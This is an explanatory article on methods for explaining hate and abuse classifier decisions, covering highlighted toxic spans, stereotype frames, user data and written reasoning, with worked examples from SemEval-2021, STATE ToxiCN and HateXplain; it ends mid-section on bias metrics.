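# Explaining the Decisions of Hate and Abuse Classifiers with Highlighted Words, Stereotype Frames, User and Network Data, and Written Reasoning

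## What these classifiers decide and what counts as explaining a decision

A hate or abuse classifier is a program that takes a piece of text, usually one post or comment, and outputs either a label ("hateful", "offensive", "acceptable") or a number between 0 and 1 for its confidence in a label. Social media platforms use these programs to remove posts or send them to a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure abuse across millions of messages. Most classifiers give no reason for their output. Researchers have tried to explain it by marking the words that affected it, stating the stereotype a post implies, showing how much the user's history and contacts counted, and writing out the steps from post to decision.

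For most of the past decade, the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It stays online until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how a client sends a short text and gets back scores for six attributes, including threat, insult and toxicity. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The service receives no information about who wrote the text, to whom, or in reply to what, so the same sentence gets the same score in every context. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose the threshold above which a post counts as toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a post scored 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one scored 0.7.

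### The labels

Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define it as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members. Swearing among friends and quoted rap lyrics can be offensive without meeting that definition. To see how often offensive language is also hate speech, they sampled about 25,000 tweets containing terms from a public list of hate speech vocabulary and had at least three people sort each tweet into hate speech, merely offensive language, or neither. The majority chose hate speech for only 5% of the tweets and offensive language for 76%.

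They then trained a classifier on the three labels. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), was 0.90. On hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, so more than half of the tweets it labeled hateful were not hateful, and it missed almost 40% of the hateful tweets. It also wrongly flagged some innocent tweets because they named a group, including one in which a gay man welcomed the casting of an openly queer actor in a major film.

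What counts as hate speech also depends on who defined the labels. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, compared 18 datasets and found that the same terms were used in contradictory ways. In one dataset, "hate speech" covers only threats and incitement to violence, and "offensive language" covers humiliation and insults, while in others all of these count as hate speech.

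*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) also sorts abuse, whatever its label, by whether it is directed at a particular person or generalized to a group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Explicit abuse, such as slurs and threats, is unambiguous. Implicit abuse works through irony, coded terms or insinuation. One of the paper's examples is a comment praising a beauty pageant contestant's breathtaking intelligence after she fumbled an answer. Another is a remark that "they" come north and are good at just mowing lawns, which demeans an ethnic group without naming it.

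These distinctions matter for explanation because people disagree more about some kinds of abuse than others. Waseem and colleagues cite 93% agreement among annotators for cyberbullying, which has an identifiable victim, and kappa scores of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. The figures are not directly comparable, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, but Waseem and colleagues treat the difference as real. Datasets also differ in how much of their abuse is explicit. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) examined two collections of posts about COVID-19 and counted a post as explicit if its profanity, insult or rudeness was recognizable as abuse without knowledge of the pandemic. Explicit posts made up 85% of the abusive posts in one collection and 8% in the sample from the other,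 so a method that explains decisions well on the first could fail on the second.

An invented post shows how the labels fall in practice:

> More immigrants on our street. Lock up your bikes, these idiots never buy their own.

The abuse is generalized because it targets immigrants as a group, not a particular person. The word "idiots" makes it explicit. Replacing "these idiots" with "they" would make the abuse implicit, though the accusation of theft would be the same. The post is hate speech under the definition that Davidson and colleagues use, because it insults the members of a group, but it is only offensive under the scheme that reserves the term for threats and incitement.

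### The classifiers in use in 2026

Until recently, most systems were encoders such as BERT, fairly small language models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Developers fine-tune them (train them further) on thousands of labelled posts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models do well on explicit slurs, struggle with sarcasm and coded language, and cannot explain their decisions. Large language models can give a reason in ordinary sentences, but running one on every post is slow and expensive. Platforms therefore tend to use small models for most posts and pass the doubtful cases to large ones.

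OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer kind of model that takes a written policy and a post and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Because the policy is an input, a platform can change its rules without retraining the model. OpenAI found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving in the same direction. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company was testing enforcement tools built on large language models. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it will phase the tools in, keep people on the most complex decisions and still let users appeal. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half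 of the company's content review by June. Employees have since complained that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Both claims could be true, since an average over all violating content reveals little about how the systems handle irony or coded hate. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists better explanations to users among the possible benefits of the change and sarcasm, humor and coded language among the risks.

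### Who wants a reason, and what for

If a classifier flags the post about the bikes, its developer wants to know whether it reached that decision soundly or would flag any sentence containing the word "immigrants". A table of numbers is fine for that purpose, and the developer will want one for thousands of posts, most of them less clear-cut than this one.

A moderator reviewing a flagged post has to confirm or reverse the flag, probably within seconds. An explanation helps if it points to the part that might break a rule and plainly states what that part implies, especially if the moderator comes from another country and does not know the local stereotype. Details of the classifier's arithmetic are of little use at that moment.

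The person who wrote the post wants to know which rule it broke and whether an appeal has any chance, and in some places the law entitles users to a reason. If the explanation only highlights "idiots", the writer might remove the insult, repost the rest, and have it taken down again. In *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021) doubt that highlighting alone will persuade users to accept a decision. They suggest pairing it with a reason from a fixed list of the platform's norms. They add that explanations could also serve the communities where a stereotype circulates, by naming the stereotype and giving information that counters it.

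The main kinds of explanation serve these readers unequally. For the same post they would look like this:

- Marked words: "immigrants", "Lock up your bikes" and "these idiots never buy their own". Each is a span, a continuous stretch of the text, and together they form a rationale, the words that a person or a model marks as the reason for the label.
- A filled-in frame, meaning a fixed set of questions with answers. Is the post offensive? Yes. Does the author intend offence? Probably. Against whom? Immigrants. What does it imply? That immigrants steal.
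- The weight of the author's history. Of a hate score of 0.91, the text accounts for 0.60, the author's earlier posts for 0.22 and the accounts the author follows for 0.09.
- A chain of reasoning. The post reports that immigrants have moved in and advises the neighbours to lock up their bikes. People lock up bikes against thieves. Those who "never buy their own" must get them some other way. The post therefore accuses immigrants as a group of theft, and it is hateful.

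The numbers for the author's history are attributions. An attribution is a score for how much one input, such as a word or a fact about the author, moved the classifier's output. The simplest way to get one for a word is to delete the word, run the classifier again and note how far the output drops. This works cleanly only if each word contributes independently, which is often not the case. For example, "Lock up your bikes" is sensible advice on its own, but after the word "immigrants" it implies that immigrants steal. Shapley values, a technique from game theory, account for such interactions by averaging an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

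### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility or its faithfulness, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches the one people would give or, in the paper's wording, how convincing people find it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output.

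A classifier might learn from its training data to link the word "immigrants" with the label "hateful" and respond to nothing else. It would score the bike post at 0.91 with or without the word "idiots", but at 0.08 without "immigrants". The harmless sentence "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" would also score 0.91. If the moderator's screen gave the reason "The post calls people idiots", the explanation would be plausible, because nearly everyone would accept it, but unfaithful, because the insult did not affect the score. Highlighting only "immigrants" would be a faithful explanation and would help a developer find the bug, but a moderator would find it implausible, even absurd, as a reason for the verdict.

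The example exaggerates a documented fault. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's own early evaluations of Perspective, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. The mismatch between verdict and displayed reason also arises easily. One common design adds a separate text generator to the classifier and trains it on explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such a generator is built to produce plausible explanations, which are not guaranteed to be faithful.

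They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who relies on a program's stated reason for predicting that a defendant will reoffend. In moderation the stakes for any one post are usually lower, but such an explanation misleads in the same way. The moderator who reads about the insult will confirm the removal and trust the classifier a little more when it flags the bakery.

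Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't establish that it is faithful. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation can't either, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a thought experiment. In it, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answer. A fairer test is to erase the words identified in the explanation and check whether the output changes, and researchers have turned this idea into formulas. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests on every input, so they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

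How closely an explanation must match the classifier's actual reasoning depends on what the reader will use it for. A moderator who judges the post afresh can benefit from a good interpretation of it even if the classifier never used that interpretation. An interpretation the classifier never used doesn't help a developer, or a user who wants to contest the actual grounds for a removal.

### Four properties of an explainable method

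What should an explanation of an abuse verdict contain? Mishra and colleagues propose four properties, in a position paper that argues for them and does not test them. An explainable method should:

- give evidence that the author intended abuse, which separates it from sarcasm and humor;
- point out the abusive phrases, whether explicit or implicit;
- identify the target, be it a person or a group;
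- bring out the stereotype underneath.

A method should also be able to show that a post has no target or no abusive phrase.

A careful reader can identify the last three properties in the bike post, since the phrases, the target (immigrants) and the stereotype (that they steal) are all stated or closely implied. Intent is harder to identify because the author could be an immigrant mocking what the neighbours say, and we can't tell from two sentences. Mishra and colleagues use a similar case, a comment about having had an accident because women can't drive. It may be a joke at the writer's own expense if she is a woman, but it is more likely to be contempt if the writer is a man. They conclude that information about users and their communities can support all four properties, though they warn that methods relying on a single trait such as gender make faulty generalizations.

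Highlighted words alone identify only the phrases, and perhaps the target if the post names it. A stereotype frame has slots for the target, the stereotype and the intent, but writing "probably" in the intent slot doesn't provide evidence of intent. The history of the post's author is relevant mainly to intent. Written reasoning can cover the phrases, target, stereotype and intent.

All four properties concern the post, and none requires the explanation to reflect what caused the classifier's decision. The imaginary classifier that responds only to the word "immigrants" could be paired with a text generator that correctly names the phrases, the target and the stereotype and argues fairly about intent. The explanations would then have all four properties, but the classifier would still flag the bakery example. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately.

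## Predicting the offending words in the toxic spans task

The simplest way to explain a classifier's decision to a moderator is to highlight the offending words in the post. In 2021, SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, included a contest in producing such highlights, described in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021). Entrants received posts that people had already judged toxic and had to return the characters responsible for the toxicity, or an empty list if no particular words were responsible. Almost 500 people signed up, and 91 teams submitted valid predictions.

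### The posts and their annotators

The posts came from Civil Comments, a start-up that had readers of news sites moderate one another's comments. After it shut down in 2017, its founders worked with Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective API, to release more than two million of the comments. Crowd workers rated these for toxicity, and the organisers drew their data from the roughly 30,000 that a majority of at least three raters called toxic.

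A new round of crowd workers, between two and seven per post, highlighted each stretch of text that made the post toxic. Workers who thought that a post wasn't toxic, or that all of it would need highlighting, ticked a box and highlighted nothing. The organisers then kept every character that a majority of the post's raters had highlighted. This gave them 10,629 posts, of which they reserved 2,000 for the final test. The posts average about 200 characters. The toxic spans average about 13 characters in the training set and 8 in the test set. Most training spans are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times.

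On a sample of 35 posts, the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.61, and on larger samples it stayed above 0.55. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the organisers, helps to explain why it wasn't higher. People agree fairly well about where the toxicity is once they agree that a post is toxic. Five annotators read each of 87 posts, all of which had counted as toxic in the original ratings. The kappa for the highlighted characters was 0.48 on all 87 posts and 0.65 on the 31 that all five annotators found toxic.

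### Scoring by character

The contest scored each post with F1, computed over characters. Let S be the set of characters that a system marks and G the set that the annotators marked:

- precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|
- recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system's overall score is its average F1 over all the test posts. Here is a shortened version of the post about the bikes:

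> Lock up your bikes, these idiots never buy their own.

Suppose the annotators marked only "idiots", which has 6 characters. If a system marks "these idiots", which has 12 characters counting the space, its precision is 6/12 = 0.5, its recall is 6/6 = 1, and its F1 is 0.67. If another system marks "idiots never buy their own", which has 26 characters, its recall is still 1, but its precision falls to 6/26 = 0.23 and its F1 to 0.38. The second system loses points for including the accusation of theft, which is arguably the worst part of the post.

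If the annotators marked nothing in a post, recall would require dividing by zero, so the organisers give a system 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. This rule can penalise a useful answer. If the example post said "they" instead of "these idiots", and most annotators found no particular words to highlight, a system that marked "never buy their own" would score 0, although a moderator would probably find that more useful than the empty list that would score 1.

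### Two ways to find the words

Most teams treated the task as supervised labelling. They fine-tuned an encoder such as BERT on the annotators' highlights to tag each token (a word or part of one) as the beginning of a toxic span, inside one, or outside. The winning team, HITSZ-HLT, combined two of these taggers with a third model that predicted where each span starts and ends. The team kept the characters that at least two of the three models had marked, and scored 70.83 out of 100.

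A few teams trained a classifier without highlights, using whole posts that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then computed an attribution for each word and marked the words whose attribution passed a threshold. The best of these systems used BERT with SHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, and scored 59.87, about 11 points behind the winner.

| Method | Uses highlights from the training data | F1 |
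|---|---|---|
| HITSZ-HLT's combination of three models | Yes | 70.83 |
| List of words common in the training highlights | Yes | 64.98 |
| BERT classifier with SHAP | No | 59.87 |
| Linear classifier with LIME | No | 59.21 |
| LSTM classifier with attention weights | No | 50.07 |
| LSTM classifier with word deletion | No | 38.29 |
| Random marking | No | 12.22 |

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the post. An LSTM is an older type of neural network, and attention weights are numbers that set how much each word counts when a network processes the text. Word deletion, the simplest method, did worst of those the entrants reported.

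The word list beat every system based on attributions. It had the advantage of using the highlighted words in the training data, but its score also shows that much of the task is recognising common insults.

The gap between training with and without highlights depends on the model and is not always 11 points. In a follow-up using a different version of the data, Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained the same kind of network both ways. An LSTM trained on highlights scored 58.9. One trained only on whole-post labels, with spans taken from its attention weights, scored 57.7, and 58.8 after they added 80,000 more training posts. For BERT, however, the gap was more than 10 points.

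### The highlight as a second prediction

A tagger trained on highlights predicts which words annotators would mark. It doesn't predict whether a post is toxic, and the contest didn't require it to, because every post had already been rated toxic. If a platform ran such a tagger next to its classifier, moderators would see a label from one model and a highlight from another, and the highlight need not have anything to do with the label.

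The faulty classifier imagined earlier responds only to "immigrants". A good tagger used alongside it would still highlight "idiots", so the moderator would have no hint of the fault.

Attributions are more likely to be faithful, since they come from the classifier that produced the label, but the contest couldn't reward faithfulness. An accurate attribution for the faulty classifier would mark "immigrants" and score 0, because it would share no characters with the annotators' highlight. The difference in scores between the two routes therefore reflects plausibility.

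In the follow-up, the BERT classifier was better than the LSTM at telling toxic from non-toxic posts, but its highlights were less plausible. Given one random post of each kind, BERT gives the toxic one the higher score 96.1% of the time, against 90.9% for the LSTM. Yet spans derived from BERT's attention scored 49.1, well below the LSTM's 57.7. BERT may have relied on words that people wouldn't highlight, or its attention weights may not accurately show which words it used. Comparing its highlights with human ones can't show which explanation is right.

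One response is to train a single model to both classify the text and highlight the toxic words. In *ToxiTrace*, Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) train a BERT-style classifier for Chinese so that its saliency, an attribution computed from the model's gradients, concentrates on the toxic words. They report more accurate labels and better spans. The highlights then at least come from the model that made the decision. However, training a model's saliency to fall on certain words doesn't prove that the model relies on them. Erasing those words and checking whether the label changes would help test this.

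### Posts with nothing to mark

About 5,000 of the 11,000 posts in the 2022 release, or roughly 45%, have no marked characters. One of them complains that Portlanders are moving to California and ruining the culture. Its hostility comes from what it claims, and no word in it is abusive. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also mention sarcastic posts that imply people of some origin are inferior. An annotator could highlight the whole of such a post, but a moderator would learn nothing from that.

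The true share of toxic posts without markable words is below 45%, but the published counts aren't enough to work out how far below. The 45% also includes posts that have no marked span for other reasons. Some annotators didn't find the post toxic, and in the check on 87 posts, 36 failed to get a majority for the label. In other cases raters highlighted different words, so no character reached a majority. Some spans are also missing by mistake, as with a comment in the contest data that calls someone a "despicable piece of trash". The contest version probably had fewer posts without marked spans, since its training posts average 1.39 spans and its test posts 0.92, against 0.58 in the 2022 release.

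Many entrants reported extremely poor results on these posts because their systems had learned to mark the most negative words available, even where the annotators had marked nothing. The organisers suggested that future contests include non-toxic posts and have systems classify each post before marking it. That would make the test more realistic, but it wouldn't help with implicit abuse. For such a post, the correct answer from any method that can only mark words is an empty list, which doesn't explain why the post is abusive.

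### Marking the target and the claim

Later datasets make highlights more informative by marking more than the insult. Barbarestani (2022), in *Annotating Targets of Toxic Language at the Span Level*, marked the words that refer to the target group in HateXplain, a collection of English posts with human highlights. The best model trained on these spans reached an F1 of 79%. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, merged existing datasets and labelled toxicity, target group and toxic words together. According to the paper's 2026 version, smaller fine-tuned models beat large language models on all three tasks, and models that reason before answering are not reliably better.

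The Chinese benchmark *STATE ToxiCN* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also includes the claim a post makes about its target. It contains 8,029 posts from Zhihu and Tieba, annotated with 9,533 sets of four items: the target, the "argument" (what the post says about the target), whether the pair is hateful, and which group it attacks. For a post saying that gay men are a high-risk group for HIV, the target is "gay men", the argument is "high-risk group for HIV", the pair is hateful, and the groups are LGBTQ people and others. The post contains no insult, so a system looking for offensive words might mark nothing. Annotator agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.61 for the argument to 0.75 for the group.

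Linking each claim to its target matters when a post mentions several groups. *SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark post about the rumour that people from Henan steal manhole covers. The post's writer accuses Beijingers of spreading the rumour, and the annotators recorded Beijingers as the target. Highlighting only "steal manhole covers" would suggest that the post attacks people from Henan.

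The benchmark has two scores. Under hard matching, all four items must be exactly right. Soft matching still requires the right group and the right verdict on hatefulness, but the target and argument need only be more than 50% similar to the annotators' versions. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 10* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a contest held on the same data, defines similarity as twice the number of characters that two strings share in the same order, divided by their combined length. If the annotators chose "never buy their own" (19 characters) and a system returned "idiots never buy their own" (26), the similarity would be 38/45, or 0.84, so the argument would pass under soft matching but not under hard matching.

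| Model and how it was used | Hard F1 | Soft F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned (2025) | 24.27 | 46.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples (2025) | 9.00 | 23.34 |
| DeepSeek-v3, prompted with examples (2025) | 11.48 | 27.38 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples (2026) | 8.15 | 27.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, prompted with examples (2026) | 9.70 | 27.99 |
| GPT-5.4 in the SPAR-Hate pipeline (2026) | 11.63 | 29.11 |

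The first three rows come from Bai and colleagues and the rest from Lyu and colleagues. Prompted models have barely improved in over a year, and a small fine-tuned model from 2025 still scores much higher. The winners of the 2025 contest fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters and scored about the same as the small one, at 25.41 and 47.40. The SPAR-Hate pipeline helps prompted models a little. It splits a post into parts, prompts the model to read each part as a victim, a moderator and a bystander who knows the local culture, and then chooses among the answers.

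Part of the difficulty is deciding where a span begins and ends. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scores 60.28 on the argument under soft matching but only 17.09 under hard matching, so it often finds roughly the right passage but sets different boundaries from the annotators. Lyu and colleagues report that their system's main remaining error is marking too much text as the argument. Fine-tuning teaches a model the annotators' habits, which a prompted model has to infer. But boundaries can't explain all the errors, because even under soft matching, GPT-5.4's score drops to 42.17 when it must pair the argument with the right target, to 31.54 when it must also judge hatefulness, and to 27.50 when it must also identify the group.

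These scores also exclude some of the hardest posts, because Bai and colleagues removed texts without a clear target and argument. Even a perfect answer consists mostly of words copied from the post. For the implicit version of the bike post, it would give "they" as the target, "never buy their own" as the argument and immigrants as the group. The reader would still have to work out that the writer is accusing immigrants of theft.

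Coded references are harder for readers to interpret. One post in the benchmark says that China has more than one Ran Min. Ran Min was a ruler who ordered the killing of the "Hu", a name for non-Han peoples, and people now use his name to justify racial discrimination. When Bai and colleagues asked two models to explain the reference, DeepSeek-v3's explanation was close to the annotators', while the one from ShieldGemma-9B, a model built for safety filtering, did not make clear which groups the post threatened. A moderator who had never heard of Ran Min would need a written explanation, because highlighting his name would not help them understand the post.

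## Human highlights in HateXplain, as training signal and as test

Unlike the toxic spans contest, which didn't require systems to classify posts, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) has both labels and highlights for the same posts. The researchers could therefore train classifiers on both, compare the words a classifier seemed to rely on with the words people had marked, and delete words to test whether the classifier relied on them. New work on the dataset was still appearing in October 2026.

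### The posts and their highlights

HateXplain contains 20,148 English posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network with little moderation. Mathew and colleagues merged three existing lists of hateful and offensive terms and used them to find the posts. They left out posts with links, pictures or videos, which might have carried context the annotators couldn't see. They kept 253 of the 621 crowd workers who took part in a pilot. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and picked the groups it targeted from a list, and the majority decided. The researchers set aside the 919 posts that received three different labels, which left 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts.

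When the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 words on average, and posts in the dataset average 23 words. The contest's spans were mostly single insults, so these longer highlights can also include the target and the claim.

Agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. Mathew and colleagues found that two people's highlights of the same post share on average 54% of the words that either of them marked, against 36% for words picked at random. The random figure looks high, since two random sets of five words in a post of average length would share only about 13%. Short posts probably pull the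 average up.

### What the word lists let in

Researchers use word lists because abuse is rare. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) cites a finding that abusive tweets make up 0.1% to 3% of random collections. At that rate, 20,000 random tweets would include 20 to 600 abusive ones, too few to train much on.

However, a word list mostly finds explicit abuse. Three words that are common in the highlights appear in 30% of HateXplain's hateful posts, and another three appear in 47% of the offensive ones. The implicit version of the bike post would have entered the dataset only if "immigrants" was on a list. For this reason, *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) advises against using slurs and profanity to draw the first sample. It allows an exception when the aim is to teach a model how people use such words without abuse, provided the data also include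 enough implicit abuse. HateXplain's normal posts serve that aim, but its design doesn't ensure enough implicit abuse.

Scores on such data also tend to overstate how well a classifier works. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that published scores on popular datasets drop sharply under more realistic conditions, especially where researchers had sampled selectively. HateXplain's posts also come from two different sources, Gab and Twitter. Annotators called 47% of the Gab posts hateful but only 8% of the tweets, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising how Gab users write.

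### Turning highlights into a training target

To train on highlights, Mathew and colleagues had to turn several people's marks into numbers that a network could imitate. Take the short version of the bike post:

> Lock up your bikes, these idiots never buy their own.

Suppose one annotator marks "idiots", another "these idiots" and a third "idiots never buy their own". Each highlight becomes a list of ten numbers, with 1 for each marked word and 0 for each unmarked one. Averaging the three lists gives 1 for "idiots", 0.33 for "these", "never", "buy", "their" and "own", and 0 for the rest.

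The network's attention weights add up to 1, so the target has to as well. Mathew and colleagues apply a softmax with a temperature τ, where vᵢ is the average mark for word i:

target weight of word i = exp(vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / τ)

| Word | Average mark | Target weight, τ = 1 | Target weight, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| these, never, buy, their, own (each) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
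| Lock, up, your, bikes (each) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.006 |

At a temperature of 1, the highlighted words barely stand out. A lower temperature concentrates the target on the words that most annotators chose. The researchers tuned the temperature on validation data. Normal posts have no highlights, so every word gets the same target weight.

During training, the network's error has two parts:

total loss = label loss + λ × attention loss

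The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the target weights aᵢ and the network's own weights wᵢ, −Σ aᵢ log wᵢ. It is lowest when the two sets of weights match. The factor λ sets how much this loss counts in training. Mathew and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100 and chose 100, which gave the best classification. They note that someone who cared more about explanations could choose a different λ.

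### Reading word scores from a classifier

BERT processes a post in layers. Each layer gives every token a new representation, a weighted mix of all the tokens' current representations. The weights in that mix are called attention weights, and each layer has twelve sets of them, one per head. The classifier predicts the label from a special token at the start of the text, whose representation combines information from the whole post. Mathew and colleagues therefore train the last layer's attention weights from this token to the words. The words with the largest weights form the explanation.

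By the last layer, the model has already mixed information across tokens, which weakens this method. The representation at "idiots" contains information from "immigrants" and "bikes", so a large weight there doesn't mean that the word "idiots" mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suggest in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, that this is probably why attention often fails as a faithful explanation.

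LIME computes attributions from the classifier's outputs, without using its internals. It makes many copies of the post with random words removed, runs the classifier on each one, and fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present. A word's attribution is its coefficient in that formula. If copies that keep "idiots" score about 0.3 higher than similar copies without it, the word's attribution will be about 0.3.

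DeYoung and colleagues compared attention and LIME on film reviews. Attention was more plausible, meaning that its word rankings were closer to people's, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against LIME's 0.280. LIME was more faithful, since deleting its top-ranked words reduced the classifier's confidence by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention's. But LIME has an advantage in any deletion test, because it selects words by measuring the effect of deleting them.

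### Four measures and a worked example

Mathew and colleagues took their measures from ERASER. Suppose people mark "idiots never buy their own" in the full bike post, and a classifier's five highest-scoring words are "immigrants", "bikes", "idiots", "never" and "buy". The two sets share three words.

- Token F1 is the contest's F1, counted in words instead of characters. Precision and recall are both 3/5, so token F1 is 0.6.
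- Intersection over union (IOU) divides the shared words by all the words in either set, which gives 3/7, or 0.43. IOU F1 counts a highlight as a match only if this overlap is above 0.5, and then computes F1 from the matches.

The post counts as a miss for IOU F1, although the classifier found three of the five words. One more shared word would raise the overlap to 4/6 and make it a match. This sharp cutoff helps explain why IOU F1 scores for HateXplain lie between 0.11 and 0.22, while token F1 scores lie between 0.36 and 0.51.

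Both of these measure plausibility. For faithfulness, let p be the classifier's confidence in the label it gave to the whole post:

- comprehensiveness = p(whole post) − p(post without the marked words)
- sufficiency = p(whole post) − p(marked words alone)

If the classifier gives the bike post 0.91, the post without the five words 0.50, and the five words alone 0.85, comprehensiveness is 0.41 and sufficiency is 0.06. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the words lowers the score substantially, while low sufficiency is good because it means that the words alone nearly reproduce the score. Sufficiency is negative when the classifier scores the words alone higher than the full post. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which presents a later method trained on HateXplain, reports negative values and suggests that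 the surrounding text distracts the model.

Neither formula needs human highlights, so both can expose the faulty classifier, which scores 0.91 with the word "immigrants" and 0.08 without it. An explanation that marks "immigrants" has a comprehensiveness of 0.83 and a sufficiency of 0. Marking "idiots" instead reverses the two values, which is the worst possible result for this classifier.

Muscato and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency across models trained on HateXplain. Because lower sufficiency scores are better, this means the two measures tend to improve together, although the researchers interpreted it as a trade-off.

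### What training on highlights changed

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT and a simpler recurrent network, which reads the post word by word, with and without the human highlights. They took the five highest-scoring words as the explanation because people marked about five.

| Model | Word scores from | Trained on highlights | Accuracy | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
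|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | No | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent | Attention | Yes | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent | LIME | No | 0.621 | 0.386 | 0.162 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent | LIME | Yes | 0.629 | 0.407 | 0.174 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | No | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | Attention | Yes | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
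| BERT | LIME | No | 0.690 | 0.468 | 0.118 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT | LIME | Yes | 0.698 | 0.452 | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points for both models. The test set has about 1,900 posts, so each model classified roughly 15 more posts correctly, and a different random split could plausibly erase that gain.

The recurrent network's attention moved closer to the human highlights, with token F1 rising from 0.369 to 0.506, but its comprehensiveness hardly changed and its sufficiency got slightly worse. LIME's token F1 for the same network rose by only 0.021. If LIME is roughly right about which words drive the label, training changed the attention weights much more than it changed which words the label depended on.

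Surprisingly, BERT's attention matched the human highlights less well after training on them. Token F1 fell from 0.497 to 0.411, and sufficiency worsened from 0.057 to 0.160. Yet five words chosen by LIME were enough to reproduce the trained model's decisions almost perfectly, with a sufficiency of 0.004. BERT could therefore still decide from a few words, but its attention no longer identified them. A likely reason the two models differ is that the recurrent network has to pass all its information about a post through a single attention layer, while BERT has many layers and heads and can route information around the ones trained on the highlights.

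### Scores for bias against groups

Mathew and colleagues also wanted to know whether highlights make a classifier fairer to the groups that hateful posts attack. They used measures from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Each one is the probability that a random toxic post gets a higher score than a random normal post, where "toxic" covers both hateful and offensive posts. A perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For immigrants, the three comparisons would be:

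- Subgroup: toxic posts about immigrants against normal posts about immigrants. A low score means that the classifier can't tell them apart.
- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN): toxic posts about other things against normal posts about immigrants. A low score means that harmless mentions of immigrants look toxic to the classifier.
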